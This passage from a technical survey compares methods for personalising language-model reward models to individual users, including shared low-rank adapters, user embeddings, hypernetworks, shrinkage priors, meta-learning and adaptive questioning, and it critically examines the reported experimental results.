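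Fitted weights have the advantage as comparisons accumulate, because they approach the best weights the basis functions allow for that user. In Barreto and colleagues' simulation, accuracy for new users was still rising at 90 comparisons. An encoder applies the same fixed rule to everyone, and one trained on at most eight comparisons per user may not make good use of 90. Kim and Kim tested only the lower end of this range. With two to four comparisons per user, the swap-guided method scored 58.1% on the smaller model, about one point above a pooled reward model. With the usual number, it was 4.5 points ahead.

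Prototypes are easier to inspect than codes. We can treat each prototype as an imaginary user, look at the responses it scores highest, and describe a real user as a mixture of prototypes. This description isn't unique, for the same reason that LoRe's weights aren't. The meaning of a code's coordinates is even less fixed, because the standard normal prior, like PReF's penalty, doesn't rule out rotations. Kim and Kim show that their codes form separate clusters in a two-dimensional plot, but they could label the clusters only because they had assigned each simulated user a type. With real users, we would have to work out what a code means from the rewards it produces.

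## User embeddings and shared low-rank adapters inside the language model

In the methods so far, user-specific parameters enter near the end of the reward model, after a network has turned the prompt and response into an embedding, so they can't recover information the embedding leaves out. These parameters can also enter earlier, as small changes to the network's weights or as extra vectors in its input. This gives the model more flexibility to fit each user, but it usually requires more data from that user.

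### How a low-rank adapter works

A language model consists largely of weight matrices that multiply vectors. A matrix $M$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 entries, far too many to retrain for each user. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes $M$ and trains a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$h = Mx + B(Ax)$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input and $h$ is its output. $A$ has $r$ rows and maps $x$ to $r$ numbers. $B$ has $r$ columns and maps those numbers to a change in the output. With $r = 16$, each factor has 65,536 entries, so the adapter has 1/128 as many entries as $M$. The correction $BA$ has rank at most 16 because every change it makes to the output is a linear combination of the 16 columns of $B$.

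### Low rank within an update and across users

A LoRA adapter has low rank within one weight update, but this doesn't mean that users resemble each other. If 256 users each train their own rank-16 adapter, their updates placed side by side can have rank 4,096, the highest possible.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, add a constraint across users. Their method, P-ShareLoRA, gives user $u$ the update $\Delta_u = BW_u$, where everyone has the same $B$ and only $W_u$ is personal. Placed side by side, the updates are

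$$[\Delta_1, \Delta_2, \dots, \Delta_N] = B\,[W_1, W_2, \dots, W_N]$$

and this wide matrix has rank at most $r$, however many users there are.

But users can still differ in many more than $r$ ways. Each $W_u$ has $r$ rows and 4,096 columns, so with $r = 16$ it has 65,536 parameters. The shared factor restricts how a layer's output can change, and each user's own factor determines which inputs trigger those changes. In LoRe, a rank of 16 means that only 16 numbers describe a user. The two methods coincide if $W_u$ has a single column, because $BW_u$ is then a vector of 4,096 numbers that can serve as the user's reward head.

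### Training the shared factor

Liu and colleagues fit $B$ and all the $W_u$ together, by making everyone's observed choices as probable as possible. They tried three ways of starting:

- The standard version sets $B$ to zero and each personal factor to random numbers.
- The global version first trains one ordinary adapter on everyone's comparisons for two epochs (passes through the data). It then gives each user a copy of the personal factor and trains for one more epoch.
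- The warm-up version does the same, but spends only 0.3 epochs on the pooled adapter and 2.7 on the personal ones.

The starting point matters because the model has no separate term for the preferences users share. In the standard version, training has to fit each user's factor to these shared preferences as well as the individual ones, using only that user's comparisons. After pooled training, the factor already reflects the shared preferences, so the user's comparisons are only needed to fit how that user differs from them.

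Either factor can be shared. Earlier work on adapters for several tasks recommended sharing $A$, the factor applied to the input, because it was more similar across tasks than $B$. For reward models, however, Liu and colleagues found that sharing $B$ gave higher accuracy for every annotator and for both of the language models they tested.

### What the bound says about diversity

Their theory compares each user's true weights with the weights at the start of training. Place these differences side by side, as above, and call the singular values of the resulting matrix $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$. Two quantities summarise them:

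$$\nu = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{N}, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{tail}} = \sum_{j>r}\sigma_j^2$$

Liu and colleagues call $\nu$ the condition number. It measures how strongly the average user draws on the weakest of the $r$ shared directions. $\Sigma_{\text{tail}}$ measures what $r$ directions leave out, and it is zero if a single $B$ can fit every user exactly.

They interpret a large $\nu$ as a sign that users are similar, but it means that all $r$ directions get enough use to be identified from the data. If all users need exactly the same rank-one update and $r = 2$, the second singular value is zero, so $\nu$ is zero even though the users are identical. In the earlier example of users who differ a lot on conciseness and hardly at all on formality, $\nu$ would be 0.01.

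Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on a user's loss in expected reward is

$$\text{error}_u^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{r(d_{\text{out}} + N d_{\text{in}})}{N n\,\nu} + \frac{r\,d_{\text{in}}}{n} + \frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{\Sigma_{\text{tail}}}{N}} + b_u$$

where $d_{\text{out}}$ and $d_{\text{in}}$ are the numbers of rows and columns of the weight matrix. The last term, $b_u$, is the squared size of the part of user $u$'s true update that the best shared directions can't express. It stays the same however many comparisons the user makes, and it is largest for people with unusual tastes.

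With 1,000 users, $r = 16$ and a square matrix 4,096 wide, the shared factor $B$ adds about 66 parameters per user, while the personal factor adds 65,536. Having more users reduces only the shared factor's 66. Separate adapters would have 131,072 parameters per user, so sharing $B$ saves at most half. Liu and colleagues emphasise the roughly 256-fold saving over retraining the full matrix, but most of that comes from using LoRA rather than from sharing $B$.

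They also write in their summary that the number of comparisons needed for a target error $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon$. It should grow as $1/\epsilon^2$ because the bound limits the squared error, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

The guarantee is probably also narrower than they claim. They present it as covering smooth reward functions of any form, but one step of the proof requires reward models with similar predictions to have similar weights. They derive this from the mean value theorem, which gives only the converse, that models with similar weights have similar predictions. If some weights have no effect on the predictions, no amount of data can determine them, so the step needs a further assumption about the network.

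### A test on five busy annotators

Liu and colleagues used the same five busy Reddit TL;DR workers as Park and colleagues. They set the adapter rank to 32 and adapted the attention query and key matrices in every layer. The best version of P-ShareLoRA predicted 74.65% of held-out choices with Llama-3 8B and 66.93% with GPT-J 6B. They report 73.25% and 66.13% for the best existing algorithms.

The warm-up version did best on Llama and the global version on GPT-J. With 6,190 test comparisons, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the gain on GPT-J could well be due to chance. The gain on Llama is more convincing, but still small.

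The experiment also provides little evidence about users with few comparisons. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers, so at rank 32 each worker's personal factors contain about 8.4 million numbers, or roughly 1,560 for each of the worker's 5,373 training comparisons. Fitting so many numbers works partly because the pooled start and short training keep users near the common solution. PRISM participants made far fewer judgements than these workers, and Liu and colleagues did not test P-ShareLoRA on unseen users.

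### A user embedding at the start of the prompt

A second approach uses the same weights for every user and changes the input. A language model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* describes P-RLHF, which puts a few extra vectors in front of these. The extra vectors don't correspond to any words, and training adjusts them like other parameters, which is why such a prefix is called a soft prompt. Each user ID has its own prefix, called the user embedding. A prefix of ten vectors of width 4,096 contains 40,960 numbers.

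The researchers propose two main ways to build a user's embedding. In the individualised version, user $u$'s embedding is $e_u = e_0 + o_u$, a generic embedding plus a personal offset. In the cluster version, it is a weighted combination of $K$ shared embeddings, $e_u = \sum_k w_{u,k}v_k$, so each user adds only $K$ numbers. Users would form actual clusters if each had all their weight on one $v_k$. The cluster version is again low-rank across users, but the user weights now mix inputs to the language model. The personal reward is generally not a weighted sum of $K$ reward functions, because the model processes the mixture in many nonlinear steps.

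P-RLHF trains the embeddings and the language model together with a personalised form of DPO. In DPO, the language model itself defines the reward:

$$r_u(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x,u)$ is the probability of the response given the prompt and the user's embedding, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, and $\beta$ is a constant. If $\beta = 0.1$, a response that has become 1,000 times likelier for this user than it was originally has a reward of 0.69. The loss for one comparison is

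$$-\alpha\log\sigma\big(r_u(x,y^+)-r_u(x,y^-)\big) - (1-\alpha)\log\sigma\big(r_0(x,y^+)-r_0(x,y^-)\big)$$

The first term uses the user's own embedding. The second uses the generic embedding, $e_0$, on the same comparison. This trains $e_0$ to represent the pooled preference, which makes it a sensible default for unknown users. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the two terms count equally. If a user has written a self-description, the prompt includes that too.

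PAL's test included this training method, P-DPO. It has no adaptation step for unseen users, so those with no text about them all get the same responses to the same prompt.

### How well the embeddings capture a taste

The simplest experiment assigned artificial preferences to ten TL;DR workers, as in PAL's test. Seven preferred longer summaries and three preferred shorter ones. After training, the language model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. The researchers count this as correct. If shorter always wins, the reward sets no minimum length, and an empty summary scores highest. The result shows that the embeddings captured the preferences, but also that the reward extrapolated far beyond the data, since none of the summaries in the comparisons were empty.

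The next experiment used six simulated users, each with a single preference, such as for concise or unfriendly answers. GPT-4 made their choices and later judged the results. P-RLHF's responses beat those of a model trained with ordinary DPO 91% of the time on average, and those of a model with the user's true preference written in its prompt 70% of the time. But the prompted model had received no preference training, so P-RLHF's advantage over it may come partly from training rather than from a better description of the user.

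The third experiment used PRISM. GPT-4o played each participant, using their profile and feedback, and compared responses on 76 conversation turns from ten seen and ten unseen users. The three P-RLHF models won between 62% and 66% of turns against ordinary DPO, which also had the participants' written profiles. A tie counted as a win for both sides, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. If two equally good models tied on 30% of turns and split the rest, each would score 65%.

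The best cluster model, with $K = 100$, won only one more turn than the individualised model, so the result hardly supports the claim that clusters work best. For the ten unseen users, the models had only the generic embedding and the written profile, so a learned personal embedding can't explain any gain there. A version without written profiles won 51% of the same turns, and 65% of a larger sample of 256 turns from 70 users. *PRISM-X* later tested P-RLHF with human judges.

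### Keeping the embedding up to date

P-RLHF learns its embeddings once, from a fixed dataset. Cao, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *COPE*, keep updating them as users respond to the assistant. After each response, a user gives feedback only with some probability. When they do, it consists of a written comment and a numerical score, so no comparisons are involved. Each update combines three objectives:

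1. The embedding learns to predict the user's comment from the query and the response. The language model's weights stay frozen in this part, so what the comment reveals about the user has to go into the embedding.
2. The model learns to predict the user's score. It earns one point for an exact match, plus up to one point for being close. On a 10-point scale, a guess of 6 when the true score is 7 earns 0.9, and a guess of 7 earns 2.
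3. The model learns to write responses that score well, using the real score if there is one and its own prediction otherwise. A separate model checks whether the response completes the task, and an incomplete response earns nothing.

Cao and colleagues tested this on 256 users from PersonaLens, a personalisation benchmark, instead of live users. The model received 51 updates per user and then faced new tasks that involved preferences it had already encountered. The scores, out of 10, for two feedback rates were:

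| Method | Feedback 25% of the time | Feedback 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| Written profile in the prompt | 3.57 | 3.69 |
| Written profile, with training | 4.45 | 4.69 |
| COPE | 4.58 | 4.74 |
| Written profile, training and retrieval | 4.76 | 4.98 |
| COPE and retrieval | 5.08 | 5.36 |

Most of COPE's advantage over an ordinary written profile comes from training the assistant. Replacing the trained profile with embeddings adds only 0.13 points at the lower feedback rate and 0.05 at the higher one. Adding past dialogues to the prompt (retrieval) raises COPE's score by a further 0.5 or 0.6, so the embedding doesn't hold everything useful in a user's history. All the users were also present during training, so the test doesn't measure how quickly COPE would learn about a new one.

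### Training an adapter or showing the examples

With only a few examples from a user, a developer can fine-tune an adapter on them or simply put them in the prompt. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, compared both options on Llama-3.1-8B. Their examples are queries with a response that suits the user, so the adapter learns by imitation. They also tested their own method, LatentPersonal, in which user $u$'s update is

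$$\Delta_u = B\,\mathrm{diag}(z_u)\,A = \sum_{j=1}^{r} z_{u,j}\,b_j a_j^\top$$

$B$ and $A$ are the same for everyone, $b_j$ is a column of $B$ and $a_j^\top$ a row of $A$. An encoder computes the latent code $z_u$ from the user's examples, and the same $r$ numbers adjust the adapters in all layers. Each user's update is therefore a weighted sum of $r$ shared updates, much as a LoRe reward is a weighted sum of shared reward functions. If we used such an adapter in a reward model and kept the updates small, the personal reward would be approximately

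$$r_u(x,y) \approx r_0(x,y) + \sum_{j=1}^{r} z_{u,j}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

where $r_0$ is the reward without the adapter and $\phi_j$ is how fast the reward changes as $z_{u,j}$ moves away from zero.

The results on PRISM below use two scores. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a response shares with the target response, and the other rates how personalised the content is.

| Examples | ROUGE-1: prompt | ROUGE-1: own LoRA | ROUGE-1: LatentPersonal | Content: prompt | Content: own LoRA | Content: LatentPersonal |
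|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.284 | 0.308 | 4.11 | 4.05 | 4.28 |
| 2 | 0.292 | 0.265 | 0.304 | 4.71 | 4.63 | 4.82 |
| 4 | 0.300 | 0.257 | 0.304 | 4.82 | 4.97 | 5.30 |
| 8 | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.305 | 5.84 | 5.23 | 5.79 |

A separate adapter did worse than the prompt in every case except content with four examples. On METEOR, another measure of word overlap, it scored below the untuned model at every number of examples. LatentPersonal beat the prompt in every case except content with eight examples, which suggests that the problem is fitting a whole adapter to so little data, rather than using adapters at all.

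PRISM is the exception among the four datasets. On the other three, a separate adapter mostly did better than putting the user's examples in the prompt. On HiCUPID, a benchmark for personal assistants, a single example raised ROUGE-1 to 0.389 with an adapter but only to 0.171 in the prompt. Going from one example to eight added just 0.01 to the adapter's score. The adapter may mostly have learned the general form of the target answers, which one example can show, rather than the user's taste. PRISM's responses come from many models and answer whatever the participants chose to ask, so they are probably less alike in form.

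### Generating the adapter from a profile

A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, can produce a user's adapter without training for that user. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, Profile-to-PEFT. A language model first summarises the user's history, and a frozen embedding model turns the summary and a few relevant past items into one vector. The hypernetwork takes this vector, together with learned vectors for the layer and the type of matrix, and returns both LoRA factors for that matrix. It is trained on many users' histories to produce adapters that help the model predict what each user wrote or chose next.

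The hypernetwork generated each user's adapter in 0.57 seconds, while training one took about 19 to 23 seconds. Training the hypernetwork took seven and a half hours, so Tan and colleagues estimate that it saves time overall only after about 1,450 users. On test users chosen to be unlike those in training, generated adapters were 58.1% accurate on classification tasks, compared with 52.8% for separately trained adapters and 57.5% for prompting with the user's full history. Prompting with the full history did slightly better on text generation. The clearest advantage of generated adapters over the long prompt was speed, at 29 milliseconds per query instead of 393.

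It is less clear how much of this is personal. When Tan and colleagues gave the hypernetwork a random user's profile, classification accuracy fell to 57.0%, still above the untuned model's 53.2%. Each user in these datasets does a single kind of task, so another person's profile may still show what the task is and what an answer looks like. The wrong profile hurt text generation more, removing about two thirds of the gain in ROUGE-1.

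The variety of the training users mattered more than their number. Training on users from 50 clusters instead of 10 raised the classification score for dissimilar users from about 0.51 to 0.56, while training on five times as many users made almost no difference. On PRISM, Chen and colleagues found that Profile-to-PEFT consistently scored slightly lower on ROUGE-1 than putting examples in the prompt, and had mixed results on content.

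### When an adapter is worth its data and storage

The number of values to store varies enormously between these methods. The first four rows below are for a single matrix of width 4,096 and adapters of rank 16:

| Method | Shared numbers | Numbers per user |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained matrix | 0 | 16,777,216 |
| Separate LoRA | 0 | 131,072 |
| Shared $B$, personal $W_u$ | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| Shared $B$ and $A$, personal $z_u$ | 131,072 | 16 |
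| Soft prompt of ten vectors | 4,096 per generic vector | 40,960 |
| Soft prompt from ten clusters | 409,600 | 10 |
| Eight user weights on frozen embeddings | 32,768 | 8 |

A real model has many such matrices. In the Llama experiment of Liu and colleagues, the personal factors take up about 17 megabytes per user at two bytes per number, or 17 terabytes for a million users. Storing only eight weights per user would take 16 megabytes for the same million users. A large company can afford to store 17 terabytes, but the server also has to load the right adapter whenever a user writes.

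The data requirement is harder to meet. Twenty comparisons can't determine 65,536 numbers without relying almost entirely on the starting point. Examples of a person's own writing are more informative than comparisons, because the model has to predict every word of them. A personal adapter is therefore more plausible for a writer with a large archive, or an annotator with thousands of comparisons, than for a chatbot user who occasionally picks between two answers.

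Generated adapters may also be useful for small models. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) notes that putting examples in the prompt works well in large models but less well than fine-tuning in smaller ones, such as those on phones. Training an adapter on the phone generally takes too much computation, so a hypernetwork generates it instead.

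Before training personal adapters, a developer can train one adapter for everyone and still fit only a few weights per user. The shared adapter lets the shared functions capture more of the differences between users' preferences. If accuracy then stops rising for the users with the most comparisons, while personal adapters keep improving on the same users' held-out choices, the shared functions don't capture some of those users' preferences, and the personal adapters' extra parameters are worth having.

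## Estimating a new user from a handful of answers

Estimating eight user weights takes far less data than training a personal adapter, but five comparisons still can't determine them. Finding the best-fitting weights is easy because the problem is convex, but a perfect fit exists for almost any set of answers, including random ones.

### Why a perfect fit is a poor estimate

Eight weights can almost always fit five answers perfectly, for the same reason that a private reward head can fit a few dozen. More comparisons help only slowly. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that eight weights can perfectly fit ten random answers 98% of the time and sixteen half the time.

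Without a penalty or constraint, the weights also grow without limit, so after five answers the model would predict the user's preferences with near certainty, even though those answers give no information about three of the eight directions.

LoRe's constraint keeps the weights finite but doesn't make them reliable. After a single comparison, the best fit puts all the weight on whichever basis function separates the two responses most, even if another separates them almost as much.

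*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reports an experiment in which poor weights made predictions for unseen users less accurate than no personalisation. On PersonalLLM's simulated users, PReF correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices for seen users, who had 45 comparisons each, but only 81.1% for unseen users, who had nine. The pooled model, which isn't personalised, scored about 90% for both groups, so the unseen users weren't harder to predict in general.

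PReF penalises large weights, which pulls a new user's weights towards zero. Before the first answer the weights are all zero, so the model gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, even though the weights of the users it was trained on contain a lot of information about what people usually like.

### Shrinking towards the average user

A prior is an assumption about which weights are likely before the user has answered anything. The simplest way to use one is shrinkage, which mixes the user's own estimate with the population average. For a single weight,

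$$\hat w = \omega\, w_{\text{own}} + (1-\omega)\, w_{\text{pop}}, \qquad \omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true weight across users, and $V$ is the variance of the error in this user's own estimate. $V$ is roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers, so $\omega$ rises towards 1 as the user answers more questions.

Suppose the average weight on conciseness is 1 and $\tau^2$ is 0.25. The weight estimated from a new user's few answers alone is $-1$, with $V = 0.75$. Then $\omega$ is 0.25 and the shrunk estimate is 0.5, so the model still predicts that this user likes concise answers. If four times as many answers give the same weight, $V$ falls to about 0.19, $\omega$ rises to 0.57 and the shrunk estimate becomes $-0.14$.

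If the population average and $\tau^2$ come from other users' data, the method is called empirical Bayes. We estimate $\tau^2$ by subtracting the average $V$ from the variance of those users' separate estimates, because estimation errors inflate that variance.

With five comparisons and eight weights, $w_{\text{own}}$ usually doesn't exist, because the best-fitting weights are infinite. We can instead include the prior in the fit:

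$$\min_w\ \sum_j \log\left(1+e^{-w\cdot d_j}\right) + \tfrac12 (w-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(w-\mu)$$

where $d_j$ is again the preferred response's scores on the basis functions minus the other response's, $\mu$ is the mean of the seen users' weights and $\Sigma$ is their covariance. The problem is still convex, and its solution is now unique and finite. PReF's penalty is the special case in which $\mu$ is zero and $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. A full covariance matrix is more useful. If people who like conciseness also tend to like informality, an answer that reveals the first taste will also shift the estimate of the second.

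### What PEBS can and can't change

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies the shrinkage formula to how people use a rating scale. PRISM participants rated responses from 0 to 100, and some gave generally high scores or used only a narrow range. PEBS, short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, keeps one pooled reward model and fits a line for each rater:

$$\text{rating} = a_u\, r(x,y) + b_u + \text{noise}$$

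The intercept $b_u$ is higher for generous raters, and the slope $a_u$ is the number of points this rater adds per unit of reward. PEBS fits both by least squares, then shrinks each towards its population value.

For 1,394 PRISM participants, one line fitted to everyone predicted held-out ratings with a root-mean-square error of 25.52 points. Fitting a separate line to each participant without shrinkage reduced the error to 23.73, and PEBS reduced it to 23.33, which is 8.58% below the single line. When Raj fitted the lines to each participant's earlier ratings and tested them on later ones, the reduction was 7.55%, so participants' rating habits were fairly stable during the study.

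PEBS predicts the same preference between two responses as the pooled reward model as long as the user's slope is positive, because a line with a positive slope keeps the scores in the same order. Pairwise accuracy was 68.34% both with one line for everyone and with PEBS. One participant had a slightly negative slope, but this didn't change the accuracy figure.

Shrinking only the intercept reduced the rating error by 7.46%, and some of this gain remained even with shuffled reward scores, so most of what PEBS learns is how generous each rater is. When one rater judges both responses, the intercept adds the same amount to both rewards and can't change the probability of a choice. The 5.7% fall in loss on held-out comparisons must therefore come from the slopes, although Raj attributes it to a minority of users with unusual intercepts.

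PEBS beat the single line when each user had at least five ratings, while separate lines without shrinkage needed 20 ratings to match the single line. At around three ratings, PEBS did worse than the single line. The variance estimates were probably unreliable with so little data, because shrinkage with correct variances shouldn't increase the average error at any number of ratings.

PEBS helped 71.9% of participants and hurt 28.1%. Its shrinkage pulls people with few ratings most strongly towards the average, which suits them poorly if they use the scale unusually. A prior based on demographic group would hardly help, since only gender was reliably linked to the intercept, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. Applying the same shrinkage to user weights would carry a similar risk for people with unusual tastes, and could also change which response scores higher.

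### Learning a starting point

In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) learn a starting point for the weights instead of averaging the seen users' weights. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, treats each user as a task and is based on model-agnostic meta-learning, which looks for parameters that a few training steps can adapt to a new task.

Training divides a seen user's comparisons into a small support set and a larger query set. The inner loop starts from shared weights $w_0$ and takes one gradient step on the support set:

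$$w_u = w_0 + \eta \sum_j \big(1-\sigma(w_0\cdot d_j)\big)\, d_j$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $w_0$ already gives the user's choice a probability of 95%, the comparison contributes only $0.05\,\eta\,d_j$. A choice that had a probability of 20% contributes 16 times as much. The outer loop then measures how well $w_u$ predicts the query set, and updates both $w_0$ and the basis functions to improve that prediction. Training thus rewards good predictions after a small update, which is what a new user needs. Because the update is small, $w_u$ stays near $w_0$, much as if the fit included a penalty for moving away from it.

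The outer loop also gives more influence to users whose query loss $L$ is high, by multiplying each loss by $\sigma((L-t)/\gamma)$. In the main experiments, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the threshold $t$ is the median loss in a batch of two users. For example, losses of 1.2 and 0.4 have a median of 0.8 and get factors of 0.69 and 0.31. This keeps training from serving only the users who are easy to predict. But inconsistent answers can also cause a high loss, and a larger factor then gives more influence to noise.

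On PRISM, Meta Reward Modeling predicted 65.2% of unseen users' choices, compared with 64.2% for a pooled reward model. On Reddit TL;DR, with 50 comparisons from each unseen user and 100 from each seen user, it predicted 69.6%, compared with 67.8% for the pooled model. However, Meta Reward Modeling used embeddings from a newer reward model than the pooled model did. With the pooled model's embeddings, it predicted 64.9% on PRISM and 69.0% on Reddit TL;DR, gains of 0.7 and 1.2 points.

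It is also unclear how much of this gain comes from adaptation. Cai and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, whose first step changes each weight by about the learning rate (0.001 on PRISM). Such a step will rarely change which response scores higher unless the basis functions have a very large scale. Accuracy for unseen users rose with the number of examples, so adaptation seems to have some effect. But going from one basis function to two improved accuracy only slightly, and adding more made no noticeable difference.

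The ablations support the learned starting point more than the emphasis on difficult users. On PRISM, accuracy for unseen users fell from 64.9% to 63.1% without meta-learning, and to 64.5% without the extra weight on high losses. For the tenth of users with the lowest accuracy, the full method averaged 37.9%, below chance. Such low scores may be mostly luck, although Cai and colleagues interpret them as a sign that these users are hard to learn. If every user had nine held-out pairs and the model had a 65% chance of predicting each one correctly, the lowest tenth would still average about 37%.

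### A distribution over what a user likes

Variational reward factorization represents a new user by a probability distribution, in contrast to LoRe and PReF, which fit a single set of weights. Like variational preference learning, it uses an encoder, so a new user needs no optimisation. The encoder turns each comparison into a normal distribution over positions in a 64-dimensional preference space, with a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $s_i^2$ for each coordinate. It then combines these into one distribution for the user:

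$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/s_i^2}{\sum_i 1/s_i^2}, \qquad s_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/s_i^2}$$

If two comparisons give position estimates of 1 and 3 on some coordinate, with variances of 1 and 0.5, the second gets twice the weight because its variance is half as large. The combined estimate has a mean of 2.33 and a variance of 0.33.

Each basis reward function has a normal distribution in the same space as the user's. The method measures how far the user's distribution is from each one, comparing means and standard deviations. It then turns the distances into non-negative weights that sum to one, giving closer functions more weight. Training also pulls users' distributions towards those of the basis functions, which act as a prior learned from the whole population.

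Uncertainty enters the prediction through disagreement between the basis functions. Let $d_k$ be the difference between two responses' scores on function $k$. The method computes the weighted mean $m = \sum_k w_k d_k$ and variance $v = \sum_k w_k(d_k - m)^2$, and predicts that the user prefers the first response with probability

$$\sigma\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

In the earlier example with $d = (2,-1)$, a user with weights (0.9, 0.1) has $m = 1.7$ and $v = 0.81$, and the probability falls from 0.85 to 0.81. With weights (0.7, 0.3), it falls from 0.75 to 0.70. In effect, the method treats the weights as the probabilities that the user belongs to each type, so a user whose taste is a 70 to 30 mixture gets the same reduction as one whose type is uncertain.

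The variance $s_u^2$ is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty. It falls with every comparison, even one that contradicts the others, because the encoder processes each comparison separately. It therefore reflects how many answers a user has given, but not whether they are consistent.

Dividing $m$ by a positive number, like multiplying rewards by a positive slope in PEBS, can't change which response wins. It can improve accuracy only through training, where it weakens the influence of pairs on which the basis functions disagree. This effect on training seems to matter, because replacing the new loss with the ordinary one reduced accuracy for unseen PRISM users from 61.6% to 58.1%, below the pooled model's 60.2%. The method also reduced the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies on PRISM from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points, but on TL;DR with 150 comparisons per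 seen user, its gap was slightly larger than the pooled model's.

The following results are for unseen users. On TL;DR, both methods used 150 comparisons per seen user. The figures for Meta Reward Modeling come from runs with the same embeddings as its baseline.

| Method | Dataset | Data from each new user | Pooled model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Reward Modeling | PRISM | about 3 conversations | 64.2% | 64.9% |
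| Meta Reward Modeling | Reddit TL;DR | 50 comparisons | 68.2% | 69.5% |
| Variational reward factorization | PersonalLLM | 9 comparisons | 90.5% | 95.1% |
| Variational reward factorization | PRISM | about 10 comparisons | 60.2% | 61.6% |
| Variational reward factorization | Reddit TL;DR | 50 comparisons | 60.4% | 62.4% |

The largest gain is on PersonalLLM, whose simulated users were given very diverse preferences. On human data, the gains are 0.7 to 2 points. The pooled model in Cai and colleagues' experiments scored higher on PRISM than variational reward factorization did, probably because its embeddings come from an 8-billion-parameter reward model rather than a 0.6-billion-parameter language model. The two experiments split the data differently, so the comparison is inexact, but the choice of base model seems to matter more than personalisation.

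### Updating beliefs about a user's type

Bayes' rule shows how quickly a few answers can identify a user if the population has known types. Suppose there are two equally common types, and their probabilities of choosing a certain kind of response are 0.85 and 0.33. When a new user chooses it, the odds in favour of the first type are multiplied by $0.85/0.33$, or about 2.6. After three such choices, the odds are

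$$\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\left(\frac{0.85}{0.33}\right)^3 \approx 17$$

or about 17 to 1, which is a probability of 94%. If the fourth choice goes the other way, the odds are multiplied by $0.15/0.67$ and fall to just under 4 to 1. A single inconsistent answer weakens the conclusion without reversing it.

If only one user in ten is of the first type, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the same three choices raise them to only 1.9 to 1. With the prior, the model needs fewer answers from typical users but more from unusual users, because their answers have to outweigh it.

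The choice of question also matters, because an answer reveals little about a user's type if both types would probably give it. For example, if one type would choose a particular response with probability 0.85 and the other with probability 0.80, seeing a new user make three such choices raises the odds that they are the first type from even to only 1.2 to 1.

### Choosing which questions to ask

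PReF selects the comparison on which the user's estimated reward gap is most uncertain. It keeps a matrix of what the user's earlier answers have revealed:

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_j \sigma'(w\cdot d_j)\, d_j d_j^\top$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function, which is 0.25 for a toss-up and near zero when the answer was predictable. A possible new pair with score difference $d$ is then rated by $\sqrt{d^\top H^{-1} d}$.

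Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the user has answered four questions with $d = (2, 0)$ while the estimated weights were near zero. Each answer adds $0.25 \times 4 = 1$ to the first diagonal entry, so $H$ has 5 and 1 on its diagonal. Another pair with $d = (2, 0)$ gets a rating of 0.89, while a pair with $d = (0, 2)$ gets 2. PReF therefore asks about the second function next. It can also generate a suitable pair by steering the language model towards two responses that differ along the most uncertain direction.

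In simulations by Shenfeld and colleagues, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. After 5, 10 and 20 answers, PReF scored 77%, 83% and 85%, while variational preference learning scored 78%, 80% and 80%. (The paper's text and its table caption disagree about whether these are win rates or a measure of ranking accuracy.) Variational preference learning was just as good after five answers but stopped improving after ten. We might expect this, because its encoder applies a fixed rule, while PReF keeps adjusting the user's weights to new data.

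The assistant can also ask a new user directly about preferences, such as how much detail they want. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CAPE. CAPE learns from complete preference profiles which tastes tend to occur together. It then asks a new user a few questions, uses Bayes' rule to update a distribution over user types or a similar latent variable, and predicts the rest of the profile.

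CAPE can select questions by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the user's type. The question in the earlier example, with answer probabilities of 0.85 and 0.33 for the two types, has a gain of 0.21 bits. A second question with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 would have a gain of only 0.007 bits. Its answer is harder to predict, since users overall split 50 to 50 on it and 59 to 41 on the first. A method that picks the question with the most uncertain answer would therefore choose the second, even though it reveals much less about the user's type.

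The experiments covered medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems, with simulated users who each cared about two to four of 15 possible criteria. After five questions, CAPE's responses scored 80.8% on matching users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for a language model that learned to ask questions by reinforcement learning. CAPE also needed between 2.5 and more than 15 times fewer interactions. When two users answered a question differently, CAPE asked them different next questions 39 to 62% of the time, compared with at most 28% for the reinforcement learning model.

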